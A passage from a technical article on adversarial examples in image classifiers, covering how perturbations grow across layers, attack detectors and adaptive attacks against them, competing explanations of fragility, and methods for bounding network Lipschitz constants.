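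| ImageNet, VGG-11 and VGG-13 | 84.1%, 81.6% | 53%, 78% | First convolutional stage |

The results also varied by attack. Projected gradient descent exceeded at least one limit on 99.9% of inputs and the one-step attack on 94%, compared with 80% for AutoAttack and 76% for the Carlini–Wagner attack. On the remaining inputs, every step stayed within its normal range.

In these measurements, some layers enlarge the difference much more than others, and these are not always the late layers. In the ImageNet VGG networks, the largest jump usually came at the first step. Sensitivity can also vary across the layers of vision transformers. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) estimated local Lipschitz constants in transformers whose attention layers subtract one attention pattern from another, and found that later layers were often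 less sensitive than earlier ones. The estimates came from random noise, which seldom points in the direction of greatest stretch, so they are probably too low.

### How measurements mislead

The smooth curves of Liao and colleagues can be consistent with the jumps, because averaging over images can smooth them out. Suppose that in a ten-layer network the difference for each image grows tenfold at one layer and stays constant at the others, and that this layer is equally likely to be any of the ten. The average difference then rises in even steps from 1 to 10, even though no single image shows steady growth. Plotting the difference for individual images, or at least the spread around the average, would reveal the jumps.

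The 70% share can mislead in the other direction. Total growth is the product of the steps' amplification ratios, but the share is calculated from the sum of their squares. Suppose a network has eight steps and layers of equal size, and one step multiplies the difference by 6 while each of the other seven multiplies it by 1.5. The large step's share is 36 / (36 + 7 × 2.25), or about 70%. But the seven small steps together multiply the difference by about 17, nearly three times as much as the large one. The results of Yun and colleagues show that some steps amplify attacks unusually strongly, but they don't show that these steps produce most of the growth. Adding up the logarithms of the amplification ratios would show whether they do.

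Layer size is another source of error. ResNet-18 usually has 512 features in its last hidden layer, and on CIFAR-10 it has ten class scores. If an attack changes every feature by 0.1 and every score by 0.5, the change per value grows fivefold and A_k is about 25, but the Euclidean difference shrinks from 2.26 to 1.58. Dividing by the number of features makes a step into a small layer look more expansive, which may be why the largest A_k on CIFAR-10 usually occurred at the class scores. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 scores, this effect is ten times weaker, and the largest A_k usually occurred elsewhere. The comparison with the reference limits is unaffected because both sides use the same layer sizes. A comparison with a spectral norm requires the Euclidean ratio without division by layer size.

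A missing or badly matched baseline can make ordinary behaviour look adversarial. Crops and mirror images typically change the pixels far more than an attack at 8/255 does, so their differences start out larger and may have less room to grow. Some of the gap between 3.6% and 87.5% may therefore reflect the size of the change rather than its direction. Comparing the attack with random noise of exactly the same length separates the two effects. The choice of harmless changes also matters. In a related test, Yun and colleagues set an alarm threshold using random noise alone, with a target of 5% false alarms. That threshold flagged 66% of crops and 54% of mirror images, whereas one set using noise, crops and mirror images together kept false alarms between about 4% and 6%.

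Measurements that use only a weak attack can miss the growth altogether. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) counted active features in ResNet-18 using sparse autoencoders, which break a layer's activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. In the network's last stage, images perturbed by projected gradient descent activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images, while images perturbed by a one-step attack activated only 1.02 times as many. The paper counted features rather than measuring distances, but a weak attack can hide growth in an amplification ratio too.

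### Detecting attacks from the jumps

If attacks cause unusual jumps in the feature difference, a system could watch for them and reject suspicious inputs. But a deployed system receives only one version of each image, so it needs a substitute for the clean version to compute a difference.

Mumcu and Yilmaz (2025), in *Universal and Efficient Detection of Adversarial Data*, use the fact that attacks affect early and late layers unequally. Their detector predicts late features from early ones and flags an input when the prediction error is large. Yun and colleagues predict in the other direction, using small networks trained only on clean images to reconstruct earlier activations from the last hidden layer. They flag an input when large errors are concentrated in a few layers. Their second test applies slight learned transformations to the image and checks whether the output changes more than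 the change in the intermediate features would suggest.

The combined test did very well against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. On CIFAR-10, when an AutoAttack input was randomly paired with a clean one, the test gave the AutoAttack input the higher score 99.99% of the time. *Adversarial Examples Detection and Analysis with Layer-wise Autoencoders* (2020) had already found that attacked inputs deviate in the hidden layers, most clearly in the deepest ones.

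Some researchers increase the growth on purpose to detect attacks. Moitra, Kim and Panda (2022), in *Adversarial Detection without Model Information*, trained a small separate network, one layer at a time, to widen the gap between the average activations of clean and attacked images. The product of its layers' Lipschitz constants rose with the gap, and they concluded that a higher constant helps detection. But a higher constant also means a small change in the input can move the detector's output a long way, which is useful to an attacker who knows the detector.

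Such an attacker aims both to fool the classifier and to avoid detection. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examined a detector that used the inner layers of a ResNet and caught 99% of simple attacks. Attacking the classifier and the detector together raised the average Euclidean perturbation from 0.169 to 0.227, and a further 28% increase brought the success rate to 98%. The images still looked unchanged. *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021) improved on this approach by adjusting the gradient steps so that progress towards one aim does not undo progress towards the other. It reduced the accuracy of four published detection defences to 0%, and the detectors caught none of the attacks.

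Yun and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their own detector, with a maximum-norm limit of 8/255. They counted a defence as successful if the classifier was still right or the detector flagged the image, and considered only images that the classifier had labelled correctly before the attack. With the detector set to flag 5% of clean images, the system withstood 33.7% of the orthogonal attacks. When they attacked the classification loss and the detector's score together, it withstood only 21% to 23%. Even flagging 25% of clean images raised this to at most 54%.

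The true figures may be lower still. The joint attack used an adjustable weight on fooling the detector, and the largest of the three weights tested was the most effective at every alarm threshold, so a larger one might have worked better. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, observe that other researchers quickly refute most papers that propose defences, so results from a detector's first adaptive tests should be read with caution.

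Evading the reconstruction-based alarm tends to conflict with fooling the classifier. On 1,000 images that projected gradient descent had successfully attacked, Yun and colleagues compared the direction that would increase the classification loss with the direction that would reduce the alarm. The two conflicted in 99.8% of cases. This may help explain why the system did much better with an adversarially trained classifier, which is harder to fool. With that classifier, the system withstood more than 93% of joint attacks at the 5% setting. That figure excludes images the classifier got wrong before the attack, so it does not show how much adversarial training reduced clean accuracy.

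Ordinary changes in image quality can also cause false alarms. With a threshold meant to flag 5% of clean images, the detector flagged 35% of images with Gaussian noise and 79% of pixelated ones. Resetting the threshold on similarly degraded images brought both rates back to about 5%, but to do this an operator has to know in advance what kinds of images the system will receive.

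## Whether growth with depth explains adversarial examples

To succeed, an attack has to eliminate the winning class's lead over some other class. If the lead is 5 and the perturbation has length 0.1, the lead must change by at least 50 times the perturbation's length. If the network can change the lead by at most ten times that length, no perturbation of length 0.1 can succeed. Bounds for real networks allow far more amplification. Szegedy and colleagues computed bounds between 2.75 and 11 for the eight weight layers of AlexNet, and these multiply to about 790,000.

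The argument for growth proves that whenever the lead exceeds the perturbation's length, the network must stretch the perturbation for the attack to succeed. When the lead is smaller, the class can change without any stretching, as in the ten-layer example with halved weights.

The growth is necessary, but it need not be the cause of adversarial examples. The difference could grow in a single layer, or its growth could be a by-product of something the network learned for good reason. A plot of feature differences by layer shows where they grew, but not why the network is sensitive in that direction. If accumulation over many layers were the cause, shallow classifiers should resist attacks much better than deep ones.

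### A classifier with one layer

Szegedy and colleagues compared attacks on small neural networks with attacks on linear classifiers, which map the pixels of a handwritten digit to ten scores through a single weight matrix. The distortions below are root-mean-square changes per pixel, averaged over the training images, that reduced training accuracy to 0%.

| Classifier | Test error | Distortion |
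|---|---|---|
| Linear, weak weight penalty | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, stronger penalty | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, very strong penalty | 20% | 0.14 |
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |

The linear classifier with the weak penalty has no later layers in which a difference could grow, yet it was about as easy to fool as the networks with two hidden layers. Adversarial examples therefore don't require depth. The comparison is weaker evidence about how much depth contributes in large networks, because two hidden layers are few and the classifiers also differ in accuracy.

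The penalty on large weights more than doubled the distortion that the linear classifier tolerated. Smaller weights alone cannot explain this, because scaling down all the weights and offsets by the same factor does not move the class boundaries. The penalty must have changed which pixel patterns the classifier used, and test error rose from 7.4% to 20%.

Depth can even be an advantage. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear classifier cannot keep its scores constant around each training image and still give different images different scores. A network with a hidden layer can represent such a function, although ordinary training does not favor one. In practice, networks with constrained layers can gain from depth. In Goodfellow and colleagues' test, a one-step attack that changed each pixel by at most 0.25 fooled a shallow classifier on 99.9% of digits and a deeper network on 89.4%.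 Some of that gap may come from the attack, which is exactly the worst perturbation for a two-class linear classifier but only an approximation for a deep network.

### Many small changes added together

Goodfellow and colleagues explain the linear case by the number of inputs. A linear score is a weighted sum of the pixels, so an attacker can raise every pixel with a positive weight and lower every pixel with a negative one, and all the effects add up. For 784 pixels, weights of average size 0.05 and changes of 0.1, the score moves by

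0.1 × 0.05 × 784 = 3.92

If the signs of the changes are instead random and the weights are all the same size, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by only 0.14.

In Euclidean terms, this layer does not expand the perturbation much. The perturbation has length 2.8 and the weights have length 1.4, and their product is again 3.92. Most of the effect comes from the perturbation, which is small at each pixel but has a large total length. By this argument, growth can occur in any layer that sums many inputs, including the first. A smaller spectral norm would help only if the margin did not shrink with it.

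Similar sums can arise among hidden features. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* starts from the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features' directions must overlap. An attacker can activate many features slightly, and their overlaps with one target feature add up to a large false activation. The paper argues that an attacker can repeat this at each layer, so growth with depth is part of its explanation.

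The best evidence linking superposition to adversarial vulnerability comes from toy models that represent 100 features with 20 hidden units. Models with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced superposition. In ResNet-18, the researchers could test only the effect of adversarial training because they couldn't set the amount of superposition directly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes from theory and controlled experiments that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability.

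A limit on the spectral norm would restrict superposition directly. If a layer represents 100 features as vectors of length 1 in 20 dimensions, its spectral norm is at least √(100/20), or about 2.24. Limiting the norm to 1 would force the layer to drop features or represent them with shorter vectors, which suggests that robustness gained this way reduces the layer's capacity.

### Networks with random weights

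Untrained networks also have adversarial examples, so training cannot be the only cause. *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) studies fully connected networks with a fixed number of layers, independent Gaussian weights and no bias terms. The sign of the network's single output is the predicted class. Layers can differ in width, but the narrowest, counting the input, must be wider than a certain power of the logarithm of the largest width.

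For any fixed non-zero input with d numbers, they proved that a single step along the gradient very probably flips the sign, and that

length of step / length of input ≤ constant × 1/√d

For a CIFAR-10 image, 1/√d is about 1.8%. The constant depends on the desired probability of success and may grow exponentially with the number of layers, so the theorem guarantees less for deeper networks.

The proof shows that the network is almost linear in a fairly large region around the input. With the input scaled to length √d, the sizes of the output and its gradient do not depend on d. The distance to the class boundary is roughly the output divided by the length of the gradient, so it does not depend on d either and is tiny compared with √d. The perturbation therefore hardly needs to grow in absolute size to change the class. The bounds in the proof also keep the relative difference small through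 all the hidden layers. It becomes large only at the output, where the network combines a long vector of activations into a single number of modest size. Scaling down all the weights would not move the class boundary.

*Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2023) extends the result to many other activation functions and removes the restriction on relative widths, requiring only that every width tends to infinity along with d. One gradient step then flips the sign with probability approaching 1, while the relative size of the step approaches zero.

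Extreme depth tends to eliminate adversarial examples in random networks, the opposite of what the growth account would suggest. Bartlett and colleagues proved that a random network with at least d³ layers, each of enormous width, is very likely to be almost constant on all inputs of length 1. It gives them all the same sign, so it has no adversarial examples. For a CIFAR-10 image, this requires about 29 billion layers. The behavior at depths between those covered by these two results is an open question.

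A constant network is useless as a classifier, however. Montanari and Wu note that, for inputs spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere, a network of any depth must have adversarial examples if its output is positive for a substantial share of inputs and negative for another substantial share. This is because nearly every point on a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the boundary between the two signs. Real images are not spread evenly over a sphere, and Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay as close to linear as random ones.

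### When the network uses too little of the difference

*Feature compression is the root cause of adversarial fragility* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2024) compares networks with an ideal classifier that assigns each input to the class of the nearest known example. In one theorem, each data point is a sum of d random vectors, each with a plus or minus sign, and the sign of the last vector determines the class. Points from opposite classes are very likely to lie at least a constant times √d apart, so the ideal classifier tolerates perturbations of that order.

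If a linear network outputs exactly +1 or −1 for every point, its output cannot depend on the first d − 1 vectors, so it can use only the part of the last vector that is perpendicular to all the others. The whole vector is about √d long, but the perpendicular part is typically only about 1 long, and an attacker needs to change only that part. The number of layers makes no difference, because linear layers multiply into a single matrix.

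For nonlinear networks, the argument depends on the angle between the gradient and the line joining two examples of different classes. If the gradient has about the same length everywhere, an attack needs to move an input only a fraction of the distance between the examples, and that fraction equals the cosine of the angle. In a test with 17 inputs, perturbations of length 0.80 sufficed where the relevant vector had length 5.19. The ratio, 0.155, is close to the cosine, 0.153. Most of the evidence comes from small synthetic problems like this one, with some further tests on MNIST and ImageNet. The word "root" in the title overstates what is proved, since the proofs cover linear networks and local approximations to nonlinear ones.

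On this account, the network stretches the attacker's direction more than the direction that separates the examples, and it doesn't matter which layer does this. Shrinking every gradient by the same factor doesn't change its angle to the line between the examples, so a Lipschitz limit alone would do nothing. A limit combined with a required margin could help a great deal. Suppose two examples are 10 apart, the score difference between their classes must change by 10 between them, and no gradient may be longer than 1. The gradient then has to point along the line between the examples at every point on that line.

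### Predictive but fragile features

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes the sensitivity to the data. It calls a pattern in the images a useful feature if it correlates with the label, and a robust one if it still does after the worst permitted perturbation. A useful feature may not be robust. For example, a faint texture could average +0.01 in pictures of cats and −0.01 in pictures of dogs, and vary very little within each class. It would predict the class almost perfectly, but a change of 0.02 would reverse it. To turn that 0.02 difference into a score difference of 1, a network has to amplify it fiftyfold, in one layer or across several.

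Their main experiment tested whether adversarial perturbations contain such features. They perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image until a network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then relabelled it with that class. To a person, the new training set looks mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it classified 63.3% of unmodified test images correctly when the wrong classes were random, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 43.7% when every class had a fixed wrong class, which made the visible content of the images point consistently to the wrong answer. If the perturbations had been noise that only the first network amplified, the second network would have had nothing useful to learn from them.

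This account does not predict which layer the growth will occur in. It does predict that limiting growth will make a network more robust, because a network that cannot amplify the texture fiftyfold cannot rely on it. It also predicts that clean accuracy may fall, though this is not inevitable. Ilyas and colleagues describe a simple problem where a perfectly accurate and perfectly robust classifier exists, but ordinary training produces a fragile one.

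Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) narrowed the claim in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks on fragile features alone with four methods, three of which learn from images without labels. In the worst case, the networks kept 31% of the accuracy they reached with ordinary CIFAR-10 images, compared with 79% for robust features. Fragile features therefore look more like shortcuts for labelled training than general information about images. Ordinary classifiers are still vulnerable because they are trained with labels and can use these shortcuts.

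Ilyas and colleagues also acknowledged that adversarial examples could have other causes. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) estimated how common those other causes are. They attacked one ResNet-50 and checked whether the perturbation also changed the outputs of four copies trained from different random starting weights. If it barely affected the copies, they called the example a bug, meaning a weakness specific to that network.

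| Maximum-norm limit | Share of successful attacks that were bugs |
|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% |
| 3/255 | 39.6% |
| 5/255 | 14.5% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% |

These shares are based on the loosest of Crawford and colleagues' three cut-offs. They stress that the two kinds probably form a continuum. Training on relabelled examples designed not to affect the copies gave accuracy of 8% to 11%, about the same as guessing, and this supports the distinction. At the common limit of 8/255, nearly all successful attacks changed features that the copies also used.

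Fragile features can cause errors even without an attacker. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies unmodified test images on which robust networks outperform standard ones, and attributes the standard networks' mistakes to fragile features. These mistakes involve no difference between clean and adversarial inputs, so the growth of such a difference with depth cannot explain them.

### Experiments that separate the explanations

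Growth alone does not easily explain why perturbations transfer between networks. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of MNIST. Perturbations made for the first network, enlarged to a distortion of 0.1, caused the second to misclassify 43% of images, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. The layers' Lipschitz constants limit how far each network can stretch a difference, but they do not explain why both networks stretch the same one, as Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged. Features shared by the two networks do explain this. Perturbations should not transfer between two independent random networks, because the networks' gradients are nearly at right angles in high dimensions.

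One way to test whether the measured growth makes a network vulnerable is to reduce that growth and attack the network again. Such an attack defeated Liao and colleagues' denoiser, because the denoiser had suppressed the growth of one set of perturbations without limiting how much the network could amplify perturbations in other directions.

Crawford and colleagues tested a more selective intervention, sharpness-aware minimisation, which trains a network to keep its loss low when its weights change slightly. With perturbations limited to 1/255, the method raised accuracy under attack from 66.5% to 79.1% and cut the share of bugs from 64.3% to 27.8%. At 8/255, accuracy stayed below 1%. The average Euclidean perturbation needed to change the shared features was 0.38 with or without the method, and 1.61 after adversarial training. A defence can therefore reduce one source of fragility without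 affecting the main one.

Evidence on depth is mostly indirect. Kent found similar results for ResNets with 18 and 152 layers, which is hard to reconcile with depth being the main cause. A direct test would vary the number of layers while holding clean accuracy, margins and the network's overall Lipschitz constant fixed, and compare the smallest perturbations that fool each network. If smaller perturbations still fooled the deeper networks, depth would matter in some way beyond its effect on the overall Lipschitz constant.

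Builders can defend a network without waiting for that result, because a small enough Lipschitz constant relative to the margin blocks the attack whatever made the network sensitive. But the cause affects how much clean accuracy the network may lose. Removing a blind spot that serves no purpose need not reduce clean accuracy, while a network that gives up a fragile feature loses whatever that feature contributed, unless it can learn a robust one in its place.

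## Bounding the growth in a given network

Guaranteeing a prediction with a Lipschitz constant requires an upper bound on the constant that covers every permitted input. An overestimate only weakens the guarantee, while an underestimate makes it false. Attacks, random pairs of images and the Jacobian at a single image give only lower bounds, because they measure how much the network stretches particular inputs. The simplest upper bound is the product bound, which requires the norm of each layer.

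### Dense layers

For a dense layer, in which every output depends on every input, this is the spectral norm of the weight matrix W. Power iteration, the power method that Roth and colleagues compared with a gradient attack, finds it as follows:

1. Start with a random vector v of length 1.
2. Compute u = Wv.
3. Compute Wᵀu, where Wᵀ is the transpose of W, and divide it by its length to get a new v.
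4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the length of Wv stops changing. That length is the estimate.

The matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) has spectral norm 3, and starting from (1, 0) gives estimates of 2.236, 2.984 and 2.9998.

The estimates approach 3 from below, as they approach the spectral norm of any matrix, because a matrix cannot stretch a vector by a factor larger than its spectral norm. Stopping early therefore underestimates the norm, and the resulting bound on growth may not hold. If the estimate is 5% too low at each of 50 layers, the product is too low by a factor of 13. A full singular value decomposition is slower but leaves only rounding error, so it suits a final check on a trained network.

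The square root of the sum of the squared weights gives a quick upper bound on the spectral norm. It gives 3.16 in this example, but it can be far too high. For a 100-by-100 orthogonal matrix, it gives 10, while the spectral norm is 1.

Under the maximum norm, a dense layer's Lipschitz constant can be computed without iteration. It is the largest row sum of absolute weights, again 3 here. To bound a whole network, Pintore and Després (2024), in *Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, replace every weight by its absolute value, multiply the matrices together and take the norm of the result. This bound is never larger than the product of the separate norms.

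### Convolutions

Writing out the matrix of a convolution is rarely practical. A layer that applies 3×3 kernels to a 32×32 image with 64 input and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights, but its matrix has 65,536 rows and as many columns, or more than four billion entries. Power iteration does not need the matrix. As Avant and Morgansen explain, the convolution itself, with its offset set to zero, computes Wv, and the transposed convolution found in deep-learning libraries computes Wᵀu. This method accounts for the layer's actual stride and padding.

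The Fourier transform offers a more direct route. It rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns of different frequencies without changing its length. If the convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, it does not mix frequencies. At each frequency ω, it multiplies the channel values by a small matrix Ŵ(ω), and

norm of the convolution = largest spectral norm of Ŵ(ω) over all frequencies ω

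For the 64-channel layer, this means 1,024 matrices of 64 by 64 instead of one very large matrix. In one dimension, the kernel (1, 1) adds each pixel to its neighbour. It doubles a constant signal and cancels one that alternates between +1 and −1, so its norm is 2.

Most networks pad the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. Adding enough zeros before the transform makes the Fourier result a valid upper bound for them too, because neither padding nor cropping can increase the norm of a difference. With a stride of four, a layer keeps only every fourth pixel in each direction, which makes certain groups of 16 frequencies indistinguishable. Szegedy and colleagues therefore joined the matrices of each group side by side before taking the norm. For AlexNet's first layer, with 3 input and 96 output channels, each joined matrix has 96 rows and 48 columns.

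Flattening the kernel into a matrix with one row per output channel and taking that matrix's norm can underestimate the norm of the convolution. For the kernel (1, 1), the flattened matrix is a single row with norm √2, or about 1.41, while the convolution has norm 2. The flattened matrix describes what the layer does to one patch of the image, but patches overlap, so a change to one pixel affects several outputs.

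For a k×k kernel with a stride of one, the true norm lies between the flattened norm and k times the flattened norm. A single-channel 3×3 kernel of ones reaches the upper bound, with a flattened norm of 3 and a true norm of 9. Dividing the weights by the flattened norm therefore does not guarantee that the layer is non-expansive, and any certificate that assumes it is may be false.

### AlexNet and GoogLeNet

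Szegedy and colleagues' eight bounds for AlexNet multiply to about 790,000. *On Lipschitz Bounds of General Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zou, Balan and Singh, 2018) gives a bound of 2,510 for a network also called AlexNet.

| Layer | Szegedy and colleagues | Zou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 2.75 | 0.26 |
| Convolution 2 | 10 | 6.78 |
| Convolution 3 | 7 | 6.54 |
| Convolution 4 | 7.5 | 13.39 |
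| Convolution 5 | 11 | 16.09 |
| Dense 1, 2 and 3 | 3.12, 4, 4 | Left out |
| Product | About 790,000 | About 2,510 |

The three dense layers account for a factor of 50. Without them, the older product is about 15,900, still six times the newer one. The rest of the difference comes from the weights, because the two groups analysed copies of AlexNet that were trained separately. The first layer differs most, perhaps partly because of the input scale. Zou and colleagues' network takes pixel values from 0 to 255. Rescaling its input to the range 0 to 1 would multiply the bound by 255, to about 640,000. A Lipschitz constant therefore means little without the exact weights, the input scale and the layer where the calculation stops.

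Neither product accounts for AlexNet's three max-pooling layers, whose overlapping windows give each layer a Lipschitz constant of 2. Including these constants raises one product from 790,000 to about 6.3 million.

For GoogLeNet, a deeper network with parallel branches, Zou and colleagues' bound was 9.67 trillion. The bound is this large because it multiplies 21 layer constants, which lie between 2.2 and 7.6 and have a geometric mean of about 4.15.

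Zou and colleagues tested how much the networks stretch differences in practice. They drew a million random pairs of ImageNet photographs and divided the distance between each pair's features by the distance between the images. The largest ratio was 0.0073 for AlexNet and 0.048 for GoogLeNet. The bounds are about 340,000 times as large for AlexNet and 200 trillion times as large for GoogLeNet.

Much of the AlexNet gap arises because the ratios for random pairs underestimate how much the network can stretch a difference. Two unrelated photographs are far apart, and there is no reason to expect the difference between them to point in the direction that the network stretches most. When Zou and colleagues computed the greatest stretch of very small changes around each of 500 photographs, the largest value was 1.44, some 200 times the ratio for random pairs. The product bound is still about 1,700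 times as large as this value. It is uncertain how much of the remaining gap comes from looseness in the bound, since a photograph outside the sample could have a higher value.

Besides the mismatch between the directions that successive layers stretch, Zou and colleagues attribute the slack to ReLUs and max-pooling, which tend to shrink distances. A bound that assigns every ReLU a constant of 1 leaves out the ReLUs' shrinkage. To test the ReLUs' effect, they removed them and repeated the measurement on random pairs. The largest ratio rose twelvefold for AlexNet, to 0.091, and about 23,000-fold for GoogLeNet, to 1,100.

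A bound of 790,000 is too large to give a useful guarantee. Even if the top score led the runner-up by 50, the bound would show only that the prediction can't be changed by perturbations shorter than about 0.00005, roughly one ninetieth of one brightness level in a single pixel.

### Tighter bounds

For a ReLU network, the largest Jacobian norm over all patterns of active and inactive neurons is a much better upper bound than the product. But Pintore and Després point out that the number of patterns doubles with every neuron, so 200 hidden neurons have about 10⁶⁰ patterns. Even this maximum can be too high, because some patterns may not occur for any input.

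Cheaper methods recover part of the slack. Take the earlier pair of layers, in which the first doubles feature 1 and halves feature 2 and the second does the reverse, and place a ReLU between them. The product bound is 4, although the pair never stretches a difference at all. A ReLU returns half its input plus half the absolute value of its input, so the output is

W₁ · ReLU(W₀x) = ½ W₁W₀x + ½ W₁|W₀x|

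The first part is linear, and its two matrices cancel to leave ½x, which has norm ½. Taking an absolute value never increases a distance, so the second part has a constant of at most ½ · 2 · 2 = 2. Adding the two gives a bound of 2.5.

Combettes and Pesquet extended this idea to deeper networks by splitting every ReLU in the same way, but their formula has 2^ℓ terms for ℓ hidden layers. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues, 2023) uses a recursion called LipLT that reuses intermediate results. For a plain ReLU network, LipLT adds up the same terms, but the number of norms to compute grows only quadratically with depth.

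They also bounded the difference between each pair of class scores directly, instead of deriving that bound from one on all the scores together. The table shows average bounds on how fast the difference between two scores can change in convolutional networks with 7 to 10 weight layers. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes.

| Dataset | Product bound | LipLT | LipLT for each pair of classes |
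|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2,760 | 420 | 64 |
| CIFAR-10 | 140 | 23 | 11 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 2,057 | 60 | 9.5 |

Fazlyab and colleagues had trained these networks to have small LipLT bounds, so the improvement may be smaller for an ordinary network.

Semidefinite programming can tighten the bound further by choosing how much weight to give each neuron. Suppose an input change δ alters the inputs of the hidden ReLUs by a = W₀δ and their outputs by b. Each bᵢ lies between 0 and aᵢ, so bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) is never negative. The program looks for the smallest ρ, and for weights tᵢ ≥ 0, that satisfy

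‖W₁b‖² + 2 Σ tᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) ≤ ρ‖δ‖² for every δ and b

The sum is never negative for changes that the ReLUs can produce, so the output change is at most √ρ times the length of δ. The condition means that a certain matrix has no positive eigenvalue, which makes the problem semidefinite. For the pair of layers above, weights of ¼ and 4 give the exact answer, ρ = 1.

The matrix has a row for every input and every hidden neuron, so the problem soon becomes too large to solve. When Avant and Morgansen tried the method in 2021, it worked on an MNIST network with two convolutional and three dense layers but ran out of memory on a slightly larger CIFAR-10 network. It also could not handle max-pooling, so they applied it separately to the layers between the pooling steps and multiplied the results. This gave a bound of 67,000 for the MNIST network. A rival method, SeqLip, gave 72,000, but its approximation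 for larger networks has no guarantee. Splitting the network loses the cancellation between parts, which is the main advantage of a joint calculation. Fazlyab and colleagues report that later work used the matrix's sparsity to solve larger problems, but that the approach remained unsuitable for training.

Another method, by Avant and Morgansen, bounds only the local Lipschitz constant around one image. It first finds the highest value that each ReLU's input can reach within the chosen distance of that image. If that value is at or below zero, the neuron is always off and drops out of the calculation. If the input is −1 for the clean image and can reach +1, the output can rise by 1 while the input rises by 2, so the neuron gets a slope of ½ instead of 1. The method then scales each row of the weight matrix by its neuron's slope and uses the spectral norm of the result to limit the perturbation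 entering the next layer.

Each calculation is valid for one image and one perturbation size. On a desktop graphics card, a calculation took 16 seconds for AlexNet and 52 minutes for VGG-16, a network with 16 weight layers. At that speed, checking 10,000 images at one perturbation size would take about two days for AlexNet and a year for VGG-16.

For one CIFAR-10 image, the local bound ruled out successful perturbations shorter than 0.0042, about eleven times the distance given by the global bound. The shortest successful perturbation found had length 2.6, about 600 times the local bound's distance. Stronger attacks might narrow that gap by finding shorter perturbations. The local bound is loose because it still multiplies the layers' constants. In the two-layer example, it gives 4 near an input with positive features, no better than the product bound.

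| Method | Bound in the two-layer example | Valid for | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product bound | 4 | All inputs | One norm per layer |
| LipLT | 2.5 | All inputs | Number of norms grows with the square of the depth |
| Semidefinite program | 1 | All inputs | Ran out of memory on a small CIFAR-10 network in 2021 |
| Avant and Morgansen's local bound | 4 | One image and perturbation size | 16 seconds for AlexNet, 52 minutes for VGG-16 |

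LipLT is a reasonable first choice for networks of about ten layers, and a local bound is a reasonable addition for important individual images. Neither gives useful guarantees for an ordinary large network.

### Batch normalisation

Limits on the weights do not control every component. A batch normalisation layer, for example, subtracts each feature's mean, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and offset. It computes the mean and standard deviation from the current batch of examples during training, but in deployment it normally uses fixed averages collected during training.

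With fixed statistics, the layer is linear apart from an offset, and its effect on a difference is easy to bound. It multiplies each feature by

|learned scale| / √(variance + ε)

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 and a learned scale of 1 grows about tenfold. The best way to include this in the bound is to multiply each output channel of the preceding convolution by its factor and then compute the norm of the combined layer.

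A limit on the weights can be meaningless if it leaves out the normalisation layer's scaling factor. If a developer halves all the weights before the layer and then recomputes its statistics, the standard deviations halve too, so the output hardly changes even though the norm of the weights has halved.

With batch statistics, the layer is no longer linear, and the result for one image depends on the others in the batch. Take a batch of two images with features (1, 1) and (0.01, −0.01). An orthogonal layer replaces the two features by their sum and difference, each divided by √2, which gives (1.41, 0) and (0, 0.014). A simplified normalisation, without the mean subtraction, then divides each feature by its length across the batch, so the second image becomes (0, 1). If it had started at (−0.01, 0.01), it would have become (0, −1). These two versions of the second image are 0.028 apart at the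 input and 2 apart at the output. The orthogonal weights preserve distances, so this 71-fold increase comes entirely from the normalisation.

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, proved that this kind of instability can produce exponential growth with depth. They consider networks that alternate orthogonal weight matrices with the simplified normalisation, and treat the whole batch as the input. For every width of at least two there are positive constants C and c such that, for every depth m, some choice of orthogonal weights gives

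Lipschitz constant ≥ C · e^(cm)

The proof compares two batches. In the first, the features are almost copies of one another across the images, differing only by tiny components. The second batch lacks the smallest of these components, so at least one of its features is an exact combination of the others. The distance between the batches is the size of the missing component, which the proof makes exponentially small in m.

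On average, a random rotation followed by normalisation makes the first batch's features more independent by at least a fixed factor, until they are nearly independent. Some rotation must therefore do at least as well as the average, and the proof uses one at every layer. After m layers, the first batch's features are nearly independent, but the second batch still has a redundant feature, because neither an invertible matrix nor a rescaling of features can add a missing direction. The outputs are then at least a fixed distance apart, however close the inputs were.

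The result also holds with mean subtraction, provided the batch has at least one more example than the layer has features. It holds with ReLUs too, because a fixed offset keeps their inputs positive, so they change nothing, and the next layer's mean subtraction removes the offset. Soleymani and colleagues also showed that a linear classifier on top can have a margin that does not shrink with depth and still change its prediction under an exponentially small perturbation.

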